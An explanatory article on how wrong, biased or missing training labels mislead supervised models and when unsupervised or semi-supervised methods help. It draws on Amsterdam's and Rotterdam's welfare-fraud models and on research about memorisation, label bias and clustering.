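# When to use unsupervised or semi-supervised learning because the training labels cannot be trusted

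## What does supervised learning assume about labels, and how can they be wrong?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program infers a rule from labeled examples. Each example pairs a description (a photograph, a patient's test results, a benefit application) with a label, the recorded answer for that case, and the program searches for the rule that best reproduces the labels. This works well when the labels are right. But labels often come from hurried annotators, old decisions or a proxy for what the developers want to predict, and a model that reproduces them also reproduces their errors. Developers can try to repair the labels, or rely on them less by learning from the descriptions alone or from a small number of labels that someone has checked.

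Amsterdam had this problem with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Until then, an employee decided which applications were worth investigating, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on the system. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, to produce a risk score, and applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model from the city, found that the label in the training data was "investigation worthy", and that the city admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

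The city wanted to know whether an application contained errors that would lead to an unlawful payment, which is the true outcome, Y*. It had on file an official's finding, which is the recorded label, Y. An investigator who overlooks an undeclared bank account records Y = 0 when Y* = 1, and one who mistakes a muddled form for concealment records Y = 1 when Y* = 0. Sennay Ghebreab, scientific director of the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that historical data would carry historic biases into the model. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud.

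### Learning with and without labels

The textbook assumption is that Y and Y* are the same thing. In the version that Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out, chance draws a case x, a fixed true rule assigns its label, and the learner receives the pair. From the rules available to it, the learner then picks the rule h that disagrees least often with the m labels in its sample:

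disagreement(h) = (number of cases where h(x) ≠ Y) / m

When the labels are correct, the fraction of test examples on which a rule disagrees with them estimates how often the rule is wrong. If some labels are faulty, it estimates only how often the rule differs from the recorded labels, which is why Diochnos uses a separate term, disagreement rate. The calculation is the same in both cases, so a developer who sees 90 percent agreement on a test set cannot tell from that number whether the rule is right 90 percent of the time or only matches the labels that often.

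Unsupervised learning looks for structure in the inputs without using labels. A clustering program could group Amsterdam's applications by similar incomes and address histories without any data on which ones had been investigated. Someone would still have to determine which group, if any, corresponded to unlawful claims. Self-supervised learning is a form of unsupervised learning in which the program predicts one part or version of the input from another. Language models learn this way when they predict the next word of a text. Semi-supervised learning combines some labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. A city might ask experts to re-examine 300 applications and use 30,000 unexamined ones to learn what applications generally look like. The term also applies when a developer has a label for every case but sets the doubtful labels aside.

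### How labels go wrong

Label noise is any difference between Y and Y*. Its most harmless form is the random slip: a clerk who now and then ticks the wrong box, whoever the applicant is. If every label flips with the same probability η, a rule with true error e disagrees with the records at the rate

η + (1 − 2η) × e

As long as η is below one half, the better rule still has the lower disagreement rate. Suppose one label in five is wrong. Rules with true errors of 10 and 20 percent will then disagree with the recorded labels 26 and 32 percent of the time. Because the gap has shrunk from ten points to six, the learner needs nearly three times as many examples to detect it, by the usual bound, but a large enough sample will still reveal the better rule.

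Errors can also depend on the class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of crowdsourced image labelling, where workers confuse similar categories. In fraud work the errors probably lean one way, since an investigator can more easily miss hidden income than record income that doesn't exist. Let a be the share of fraud cases recorded as clean and b the share of clean cases recorded as fraud. Among people with a given description, the recorded rate of fraud is b + (1 − a − b) times the true rate. If a and b add up to less than one, ranking people by recorded risk gives the same order as ranking them by true risk. But the scores are too high or too low, so a cut-off at 50 percent falls in the wrong place. More data will not correct the cut-off, but knowing a and b would make it possible to do so.

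The ranking itself can be wrong when the error rate varies from person to person. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes this general case as P(Y | x, Y*), where the chance of a wrong label may depend on anything in the description x as well as on the true label Y*. Medical images are a standard example, because blurred or unusual scans are more likely to be mislabeled than clear ones. Systematic errors, such as more frequent mistakes for one group of people than another, are usually called label bias.

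*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers a résumé-scoring system that learns from the past scores of a biased hiring manager. Suppose 100 minority applicants have strong résumés and 90 of them would do the job well, but the manager marked down half of those 90. The training data then has 45 positive and 55 negative labels for this group, and the rule that fits it best rejects all 100. With ten times as many applicants, the counts are 450 and 550, so the best-fitting rule is the same, but the developer has more confidence in it.

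A proxy fails differently, because the record may be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses tools meant to predict new crimes, which their developers test against re-arrest. An arrest record can be correct in every detail and still reflect where the police patrol and what people report. Using medical costs in place of medical need is another well-known example. The paper distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as all offending, from those that someone could measure with enough money, such as a patient's health needs. Only proxies for the second kind can be replaced with direct measurements.

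Rotterdam's welfare model also had a proxy problem. Its labels were "yes fraud" and "no fraud", but Lighthouse Reports established that the positive label covered unintended breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones. The same data had selective labels, meaning labels that exist only for cases someone chose to examine. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes this as Y = Z × Y*, where Y is the recorded label, Y* is the true label, and Z is 1 for an examined case and 0 otherwise. A person nobody investigates therefore gets the same label as a person with nothing to find.

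In Rotterdam, cases entered the training data through random checks, anonymous tips and themed investigations, such as one covering all young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data were labelled positive, compared with about 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. A representative dataset of that size would have included about 880 recipients under 27. The training data included 52, and age was the model's most influential input.

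Lenders and courts also have missing labels, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial.

A model trained only on labeled cases can do much worse on unlabeled ones. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Only an invasive test can confirm the disease, so the models learned from patients whose doctors had ordered one. The study measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case, which is 0.5 for guessing. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing. The two sets of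 scores are not exactly comparable, because the untested patients had no diagnosis and the researchers used serious cardiac events within 30 days instead.

The reversal occurs because a patient with a normal ECG usually gets the invasive test only when something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood marker. Within the tested group, a normal ECG therefore goes along with disease that ECGs cannot detect, and the model learns to treat it as a warning sign, even though for everyone else it makes disease slightly less likely. The failure also appeared in a simulation where Schubert and colleagues calculated the ideal scores for tested patients directly from known probabilities, with no sampling or fitting, so having too few patients cannot be the cause. Choosing a better label did help, as models that learned only from disease subtypes visible on an ECG kept an AUROC of 0.680 to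 0.709.

As the sample grows, a flexible model's predictions approach the rate at which examined people with a given description have a positive record, P(Y = 1 | x, Z = 1). The user wants the true rate among all people with that description, P(Y* = 1 | x). More of the same data doesn't reduce the difference between the two rates, which can be large when errors depend on the person, when a proxy replaces the outcome, or when somebody chose whom to examine.

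Survey researchers know a version of this problem as the Big Data Paradox, which the statistician Meng summarized as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives it for election polls. If willingness to respond is correlated with voting intention, and the pollster reaches a fixed share of the electorate, the poll's error relative to its stated uncertainty grows with the square root of the sample size. According to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), two very large surveys overestimated uptake by double digits, even though both had taken steps against selection bias. In machine learning experiments, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky found that collecting more data can make bias worse when the collector overlooks label bias (*More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, 2022).

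### Outcome labels and group labels

A fairness audit checks whether a model treats groups differently. It may be missing some outcome labels, which record what happened in each case, or some group labels, which record characteristics such as a person's sex or ethnicity. Tomar (2025) notes in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that most institutions audit without complete group labels because they never collected the information, people declined to give it, or the records are inconsistent.

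The journalists who examined Rotterdam's model had neither outcome labels nor records of ethnicity. The city withheld the outcome labels on privacy grounds, so the journalists could compare how often the model flagged men and women but not how often it was wrong about each. They used command of Dutch as a substitute for ethnicity. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already warned in *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy variable and bias the results. Guessing group labels also introduces errors. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that when auditors infer race and put it into a regression, the gap they estimate for one group is a weighted mixture of the effects for several. Outcome and group labels therefore have to be corrected separately, since even complete ethnicity records would not show who had committed fraud.

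### Measures of fairness

The common measures all come from one two-by-two table, which an auditor fills in separately for each group.

| | Real case (Y* = 1) | Not a case (Y* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Not flagged** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

For Amsterdam's original model, Lighthouse Reports published enough rates to work out the main measures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

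| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Whose outcomes it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% | Nobody's |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 44% | 59% | Everyone's |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Everyone's |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 60.4% | 66.7% | Flagged people's |

Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups. Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates, and equalized odds adds equal false positive rates. All three need group labels. Demographic parity is the only one that doesn't need outcomes, but it ignores any real difference between groups in how often cases occur. Positive predictive value is easier to check than true and false positive rates because investigators already look into flagged cases, while those rates also depend on people who weren't flagged.

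The table requires the true label, Y*, but auditors usually have only the recorded label, Y. In Amsterdam, for example, a "true positive" was an application that a human investigator also judged worth investigating.

Which group was worse off also depends on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants whose applications did not warrant investigation were far more likely to be flagged, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. Amsterdam chose another measure, false positives as a share of everyone in the group (13.7 percent for Dutch applicants, 17.7 percent for the others), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its analysts reweighted the training data until the gap between Western and non-Western applicants had almost closed. In the 2023 live pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, wrong flags fell more heavily on Dutch nationals and on women,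 and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city ended the pilot that November.

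## When do wrong labels mislead a supervised model?

The share of wrong labels in a dataset poorly predicts how much harm they do. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) took a standard dataset of handwritten digits, replaced a growing share of the training labels with other digits picked at random, and trained a small neural network on the result without adjusting for the wrong labels. The network recognised 99 percent of the test digits when all the training labels were correct, 98 percent when half were wrong, and 91 percent when four in five were wrong. When nine in ten were wrong, it recognised only 9 percent, about what guessing would achieve.

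When one training label in ten is wrong, a model can get more than one prediction in ten wrong if the label errors tend in the same direction. With enough training data, the model predicts the most common recorded label for each input. It goes wrong where that label differs from the most probable true label, and the overall label error rate doesn't show where that happens.

### Relative signal strength

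Zhu and colleagues measure the problem one input at a time. For cases with description x, let p_j be the true probability of class j, and let q_j be the probability that the record gives class j. Write p_max and q_max for the largest of each. The relative signal strength at x is the smallest value, over all classes j, of

(q_max − q_j) / (p_max − p_j)

leaving out any class for which the fraction is 0/0. The denominator is the lead of the most probable true class over class j. The numerator is the lead of the most common recorded class over class j.

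Suppose a photograph certainly shows a cat, and annotators label such photographs "cat" 60 percent of the time, "dog" 30 percent and "fox" 10 percent. The labelling errors shrink cat's lead over dog from 1 to 0.3 and its lead over fox from 1 to 0.5, so the signal strength is 0.3. If the annotators chose "fox" most often, the numerator for fox would be zero while its denominator stayed at 1, and the signal strength would be zero. A value of zero always means that a wrong label is at least as likely to be recorded as the right one.

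With two classes the formula is simpler. Let p be the true probability of a positive case and q the recorded probability:

signal strength = max{ (q − 1/2) / (p − 1/2), 0 }

If 80 percent of applicants with some description have made an unlawful claim and the records show 65 percent, the signal strength is (0.65 − 0.5) / (0.80 − 0.5) = 0.5. It can exceed 1 when the records exaggerate a real tendency, for example if the true rate is 60 percent and the records show 90 percent.

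The measure depends only on which answer is more likely, so scores that are too high or too low can still mislead. If an applicant's true probability is 0.90 and the recorded one is 0.55, both are above one half, but the recorded one would have fallen just short of Amsterdam's cut-off of 0.56.

### The error that no amount of data removes

Pick a level of signal strength, κ, and let ε be the share of cases that don't exceed it. Zhu and colleagues ask how much more often a trained model errs than the best possible rule, a difference known as excess error. They prove that for any learning method that sees only n recorded labels, some problem of this kind exists on which the expected excess error is at least

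(K − 1)/K × ε + (1/κ) × √(1/n)

where K is the number of classes and the second term holds up to a constant. The first term doesn't contain n, so more data cannot reduce it. To prove it, the paper imagines a description that covers a share ε of all cases and for which the record gives class 1 whatever the true class is. The records look the same in every version of this world, so no method can do better than guess, and a guess among K classes is wrong (K − 1)/K of the time.

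The second term is the usual error from a limited sample, and it grows as the signal weakens. At a signal strength of 0.5 it doubles, and the learner needs four times as many examples to offset the increase.

The surprising part of the paper is how close the simplest method comes to this limit. If a learner ignores the noise and picks the rule that agrees most often with the records, its expected excess error is at most

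ε + (1/κ) × √(V/n)

up to constants and logarithms. V, the Natarajan dimension, measures how flexible the family of available rules is. The argument has two steps. Where the signal strength exceeds κ, any wrong answer that costs true accuracy also costs at least κ times as much agreement with the records, so a rule that agrees with the records nearly as often as possible cannot be far from the best one. Everywhere else, the proof assumes the worst and counts the rule as wrong every time, which adds at most ε.

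With ten classes, the first terms of the two bounds are close, at 0.9ε and ε, but with two classes they are ε/2 and ε. If a method could identify where the records are misleading, it could guess at random between the two classes there and be right half the time, whereas plain training follows the records and can be wrong every time. So for a yes-or-no question such as fraud, a "nearly optimal" method may still have about twice the lowest possible error.

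The lower bound applies only to methods that rely solely on the recorded labels. Someone who knows how often officials miss a case, or who has checked a few hundred cases, can beat it. The upper bound holds only if the family of rules includes the best rule for the recorded labels and V is small compared with n.

### When wrong labels leave the best answer unchanged

Zhu and colleagues call a problem immune to label noise if, at every input, the most probable recorded class is also the most probable true class. On such a problem, ordinary training approaches the best possible classifier as the data grows, however many labels are wrong.

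When the input leaves no doubt about the true class, as a clear photograph does, wrong labels don't change the best prediction as long as the correct label is still the single most common one. In the digit experiment with 85 percent wrong labels, the correct digit still appeared 15 percent of the time and each wrong digit only about 9 percent. At 90 percent, all ten labels are equally common and carry no information about the true digit. In general, with K classes, evenly spread errors leave the best prediction unchanged until the share of wrong labels reaches (K − 1)/K, which is one half for two classes and nine tenths for ten.

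In many prediction problems, the input doesn't determine the true label. For example, two applicants with identical files may differ in whether they hid income. Zhu and colleagues prove that a guarantee covering every possible pattern of true probabilities requires the errors at each input to fall evenly on all the wrong classes. With two classes and a flip probability η, the formulas above give a signal strength of 1 − 2η at every input where the two answers aren't equally likely. In a simulation with two overlapping clouds of points, accuracy was 92 percent with clean labels and 89 percent with 40 percent of labels flipped, but it fell to 65 percent with half flipped and 20 percent with slightly more than half flipped.

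The flip probability may differ from one input to another, but a higher error rate in one group is not enough to reverse the model's answer. If officials mislabel 10 percent of one group and 30 percent of another, and err equally often in both directions, the signal strengths are 0.8 and 0.4. The model needs about four times as many examples to do as well on the second group, but it still learns the right answer.

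Wrong labels can mislead a supervised model when the errors favour one class. Such errors reduce the correct label's lead over wrong labels more for one class than for another, and a narrow lead is easily overturned. In tests on small colour photographs, a simple classifier using features learned without labels kept 99 percent accuracy when half its labels were wrong at random, but only 75 percent when half were wrong in ways that depended on what was in the picture.

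### A two-group example

Suppose that in both group A and group B, 60 percent of people with a certain description are real cases. Officials never accuse anyone wrongly, but they find 95 percent of the cases in group A and 70 percent of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of a case | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recorded probability | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Relative signal strength | 0.7 | 0 |
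| Share of labels that are wrong | 3% | 18% |
| Most common record | case | not a case |

A model given each person's group will predict "case" for group A, which is right 60 percent of the time, and "not a case" for group B, which is wrong 60 percent of the time. If the groups are equally large, only about one label in ten is wrong.

With a small sample, the model might reach the right answer for group B by luck. Positive labels form a majority roughly one time in five among 25 records, about 4 percent of the time among 100, and less than once in a million among 1,000. The signal strength was zero here, as it was in the résumé-scoring example, which had the same structure.

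When officials miss 30 percent of cases in group B, the model's answer flips only for people whose true probability is between 0.5 and about 0.71. Someone with a true probability of 0.9 has a recorded probability of 0.63, so the model still classifies that person correctly. The harm from the missed cases depends on how many people fall in that range, and nobody can determine that number from the records.

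When researchers have both true and recorded labels, they can estimate how often the recorded labels favour a wrong class. CIFAR-10N contains small photographs in ten classes, labelled by human annotators, and about 40 percent of the labels in its "Worst" set are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained one simple classifier on the correct labels and another on the "Worst" labels, then used their outputs to estimate the probabilities of the true and recorded labels for each image. They conjectured that the recorded labels favour a wrong class for at most about 4 percent of the images. This figure depends on how well the two classifiers estimate the probabilities, but it is consistent with the 95.7 percent test accuracy of the classifier trained on the "Worst" labels.

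A picture of a truck usually leaves little doubt about what it shows, so most images are far from the point where the answer would change. Predictions about fraud or re-arrest are rarely that certain, so the 4 percent figure shouldn't be applied to them.

### Large networks memorise wrong labels

The guarantee for plain training assumes a limited family of rules. A large neural network is flexible enough to fit every label, including the wrong ones, and V is then so large that the upper bound guarantees nothing. Fitting individual wrong labels is called memorisation.

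Zhu and colleagues measured the harm from wrong labels in another experiment. They started with a network that had learned image features without labels, then either trained only a simple classifier on top of it or retrained the whole network. Retraining everything raised accuracy from 92.5 to 94.1 percent with correct labels, but lowered it from 87.9 to 65 percent with the "Worst" labels.

Networks are usually thought to learn the general pattern first and the wrong labels later. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves this for a small network whose inputs have two parts, one that indicates the class and one that is random. Early in training, the network fits the correctly labelled examples and assigns the mislabelled ones to their true class. As the training error approaches zero, it starts using the random parts to reproduce the wrong labels. The test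 error is then at least half the lower of the two classes' mislabelling rates. For example, if 20 percent of one class and 30 percent of the other are mislabelled, the test error is at least 10 percent. However, the test inputs in this proof contain random parts from the training set, so the bound doesn't directly cover entirely new inputs.

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, tracked memorisation in larger image networks. They computed the direction in which each training example would push the last layer's weights, then measured how many different directions the examples pushed in. This number rose while the networks memorised and fell once they had fitted the wrong labels. It peaked at about 29 with clean labels and 97 when 60 percent were wrong. On CIFAR-10N, about 94 of the 100 examples that contributed most to the peak were mislabelled.

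Those measurements show when memorisation happens, but only an intervention can show that it lowers accuracy. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds a second output trained to predict random labels, and penalises the network when those predictions are correct. The network was a vision transformer trained on the ImageNet photo collection with 10 percent of labels wrong. The penalty reduced its accuracy on mislabelled training images but kept its accuracy on the rest high. Test accuracy was highest at a penalty strength that had this effect.

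Recent work disputes both the order of events and how much memorisation harms performance. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on four-digit additions, 5 percent of them with wrong sums. At first the models gave the correct sum even for the mislabelled additions. Later they memorised nearly all the wrong sums, yet remained almost perfect on new additions. Results were similar with 2 and 10 percent wrong sums, but Du and colleagues expect performance to collapse at some higher rate.

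In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found that their networks instead fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones from the start. This happened both with handwritten digits and with addition in which the result wraps around after 112, as hours do on a clock. Liu and Lu attribute this to full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole dataset and a wrong label can affect the update more than a correct one. The result matters because stopping training early, a common remedy for wrong labels, assumes that the network fits the correct labels first.

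Liu and Lu also examined the networks' weights. With 80 percent of the labels wrong, the networks answered poorly, but their weights contained the rule for addition. When the researchers kept only the strongest periodic pattern in each unit, accuracy on new sums was nearly perfect. This agrees with the theory, which predicts that the signal would survive until about 99 percent of the labels were wrong, because the wrong labels were spread evenly over 112 alternatives. But the researchers knew what pattern to look for, and a more general method of separating the rule from the memorised labels recovered less of it.

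*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports a milder version of this for image networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. Simple classifiers built from the same corrupted labels and applied to a network's inner layers were often more accurate than the network's own output. Both the classifiers and the network lost accuracy after an early peak, but the classifiers on the best layers usually lost less. In many cases, editing the final layer's weights improved the network without further training.

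None of this recovers a true answer that the records contradict. The artificial label noise in all of these experiments was random, so the network could still learn the correct answer from the data. In group B of the example above, even a network that memorised nothing would predict "not a case".

Random errors can nevertheless hurt one group more than another once a model memorises. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, study models that can choose between a real rule and a shortcut, such as recognising camels by the desert behind them. Suppose the shortcut gives the true label for 900 of 1,000 training examples. With clean labels, a model that uses the shortcut must memorise 100 exceptions, and one that uses the real rule has none. If 30 percent of the labels flip at random, the shortcut leaves 340 exceptions and the real rule 300. The real rule's advantage has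 fallen from 100 to 40, in line with the general formula

n × (1 − γ) × (1 − 2η)

where γ is the share of examples for which the shortcut works. Training tends to settle on the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising exceptions makes the weights larger. If the shortcut is simpler than the real rule, enough noise will tip the balance towards it, and the errors then fall on the minority for whom it fails. Qiao and Low confirmed this in simulations, where more data reduced the errors of both groups. On real image collections, training methods that resist this effect did not clearly beat plain training, and the authors suspect that the problem is less severe in practice.

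### More input features can make predictions worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that giving a model every available feature can be a mistake when the recorded label is a proxy. Developers often do this because they expect useful features to help and training to discard the rest. The paper's main example is a tool that predicts re-arrest to estimate the risk of a new offence.

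For example, two people might have three past arrests each. If police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second's, the first has probably committed about 6 offences and the second about 12. If the average is 8 offences and people move halfway towards it over time, the two will go on to commit 7 and 10 offences, which will lead to 3.5 and 2.5 arrests. A model given the neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, and so ranks the less frequent offender as the greater risk. A model given only past arrests rates them equally.

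The algebra is short. Let D be the change in a person's predicted score when the model gains the extra feature, and assume enough data for both models to predict the recorded label as well as their features allow. The mean squared error against the true outcome then changes by

E[D²] − 2 × E[D × Y*]

where E denotes an average over everyone. If Y replaces Y*, the expression equals −E[D²], so against the recorded label the extra feature can only help. Against the true outcome, it helps only if D follows Y* closely enough to make the second term larger than the first. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that the feature does harm whenever D and Y* are negatively correlated among people who are alike in the other features. In practice, a developer should suspect any feature that points one way for the proxy and the other way for the true outcome. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random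 error unrelated to the features, the usual advice holds and more features are better.

The researchers tested this on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. The re-arrests were real, but nobody knows who reoffended, so they simulated offences under a range of assumptions. If people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, predictions improved when the model left out whether the arrest took place in such an area, but including this information was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. It is impossible to tell from the arrest data which assumption is true.

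Medical data allowed a more direct test because it contained both a measure of need (at least three chronic diseases in the following year) and a proxy for it (future costs). For any given number of places in a care programme, a model with 128 features about current health selected more high-need patients and more Black patients than a model with 150 features, including past costs and demographics.

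The two-group example shows that dropping a feature doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Without the group feature, the model fits a single recorded rate between 0.42 and 0.57. The model is right about both groups if group A makes up more than about 53 percent of the people, because the rate is then above one half, and wrong about both if A is smaller.

Deleting the group label may also change little, because other features can reveal the group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares several datasets and finds that label bias damages equal opportunity most where the remaining features predict group membership well. Removing the features most closely tied to the group reduced the damage.

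Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, turn this into a method for choosing features. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, and created biased scores by adding about b points for men and subtracting about b for women. They trained one model to predict the biased scores from text embeddings, the long lists of numbers a language model uses to summarise a document. The embeddings identified an applicant's gender almost perfectly. When the researchers rewrote applications to make the same person appear male or female, the difference in predicted score grew by 0.91 × 2b, so the model passed on nearly all of the bias. At b = 2.5 it put almost no women in the top fifth. Even after names, pronouns and similar clues were removed, a model comparing a random man with a random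 woman could tell which was the man 81 percent of the time.

Another model, which used only 396 features that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades and work experience, showed almost no gender bias in the same test. Adding the embeddings to these features improved predictions of the biased scores but worsened predictions of the original scores, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem would suggest. The comparison somewhat favours the model without embeddings, because the officers who gave the "true" scores were looking for much the same things as its features measure.

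The method also works less well when the model can learn the bias from its features. When the researchers biased the scores towards applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, the quality of the selected class fell as the bias grew. Degree subject was one of the 396 features, so the model could learn to overvalue it. Choosing features well therefore still requires some knowledge of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest establishing that outcome for a small subset of cases. Even if these are too few to train a model, they can help show which set of features predicts the outcome better.

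## When can data without labels reveal the right answer?

Officials' mistakes in labeling welfare applications cannot affect a program trained on the applications alone. But the program can recover the true outcome, Y*, only if that outcome shows up as structure in the inputs. Handwritten digits meet this condition well, since sevens look more like other sevens than like fours. Welfare applications may not meet it. If people who hide income fill in their forms just as people with nothing to hide do, no method can separate the two groups from the forms alone. The distribution of the inputs, P(x), must contain information about P(Y* | x), the distribution of true outcomes among cases with description x.

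### Clusters and mixtures

The usual statement of this condition is the cluster assumption, under which cases in the same cluster share the same true label. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) describe a formal version in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* It keeps only the regions where the density of inputs reaches a chosen threshold, and requires the same label to be the most probable one throughout each connected piece that remains. A related assumption places the boundary between classes in a region with few cases.

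A mixture model treats the inputs as a blend of several groups, each with its own distribution. Suppose a laboratory has thousands of blood test results but doesn't know which patients were ill. If the results of ill and healthy patients each follow a bell curve, the overall distribution is

p(x) = λ₁ f₁(x) + λ₂ f₂(x)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the shares of the two groups and f₁ and f₂ are their curves. Statisticians call the mixture identifiable if only one set of shares and curves could produce the overall distribution. A program can then estimate them from unlabelled results and draw the boundary where the two weighted curves cross. It still doesn't know which side of the boundary is the ill one.

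That is all the labels have to settle. Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, showed that once a learner knows the mixture, its excess error falls exponentially with the number of labels. Sinha and Belkin (2007), in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, give the rate for l labels as roughly exp(−D × l), with

D = −log( 2√(λ₁λ₂) × ∫ √(f₁(x) f₂(x)) dx )

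The integral measures how much the groups' curves overlap, from 0 if they do not overlap to 1 if they are identical. If the groups are equally common and their bell curves have a standard deviation of 1 and means 2 apart, D is 0.5. Each extra label then removes about 39 percent of the excess error, and ten labels remove more than 99 percent. In ordinary supervised learning, excess error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a tenfold increase in labels removes about 68 percent of it.

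Real groups rarely follow bell curves exactly. Sinha and Belkin studied a learner whose model differs from the true distributions by a small amount ε. The learner's excess error falls exponentially only until the error is about as large as ε. After that, more unlabelled data no longer helps, and the learner has to find the true boundary from labelled cases at the usual slow rate.

With more than two classes, labels are needed to match each cluster to a class. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) analyses a procedure that finds clusters in unlabelled data and then names each one by a majority vote of the labels inside it. For K equally common classes, the number of labels required grows roughly as K log K, because every cluster needs at least one. With ten clusters, it takes about 29 random labels on average to reach them all. The paper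 assumes correct labels, so the vote can fail only when the clusters match the classes poorly or there are too few labels. If the labels are unreliable, the wrong class can win the vote even in a cluster that matches its class perfectly.

### Naming a cluster with unreliable labels

Take a cluster in which every case has the same true label, and suppose each recorded label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. With 25 labels, the vote gives the cluster the wrong name if at least 13 of them are wrong, which happens with probability

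Σ C(25, k) × η^k × (1 − η)^(25 − k), for k from 13 to 25

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of 25. The table gives the result for two error rates and three numbers of labels.

| Labels in the cluster | Chance of a wrong name, 30% of labels wrong | Chance of a wrong name, 60% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 85% |
| 101 | about 0.001% | 98% |

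Extra labels help when 30 percent of labels are wrong and do harm when 60 percent are, because the vote goes to whichever label officials record more often. A wrong vote mislabels every case in the cluster.

Clustering offers some protection that a flexible supervised model lacks. The learner makes one decision per cluster, so it cannot memorise individual wrong labels, and it can outvote a local bias. Suppose officials mislabel 60 percent of the applications from one neighbourhood and 10 percent of all others, and the neighbourhood supplies a fifth of a cluster. A label picked at random from the cluster is then wrong 20 percent of the time, but a majority vote among 25 such labels is wrong only about once in 2,700 times. A supervised model with access to the address would learn the officials' usual mistake in that neighbourhood. But if the neighbourhood's applications form their own cluster,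 the vote is wrong 85 percent of the time. Clustering therefore protects against errors that are scattered or concentrated in a small part of a cluster, but not against a bias that the whole cluster shares.

Real clusters also rarely contain only one class. If 80 percent of a cluster's members are true cases and 30 percent of labels are wrong at random, 62 percent of the members will be labeled "case". A majority vote among 25 of those labels then gives the cluster the wrong name about 11 percent of the time. Even when the vote is right, the name is wrong for the fifth of the members that are not cases.

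### How many labels can unlabelled data save?

Ben-David and colleagues asked how much unlabelled data helps a learner that assumes nothing about how the inputs relate to the labels. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of the input distribution, which is more than any real sample could provide. In their simplest problem, the inputs lie on a line and every case below an unknown threshold is positive. The labelled examples narrow the threshold down to the gap between the highest positive case and the lowest negative one. An ordinary learner can pick one end of the gap, while one that knows the distribution can pick the point with half of the gap's unlabelled cases on each side, which halves its worst mistake. For an error of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, 300 labels are enough for the ordinary learner and about 185 for the informed one. As the required confidence rises, the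 saving in labels approaches a factor of two, which it cannot exceed for smooth distributions.

The proof treats the line as a strip of rubber that can be stretched to make any smooth distribution flat without changing which cases lie below the threshold. A peak or valley in the unlabelled data therefore reveals nothing about the threshold unless there is reason to believe that thresholds occur in valleys.

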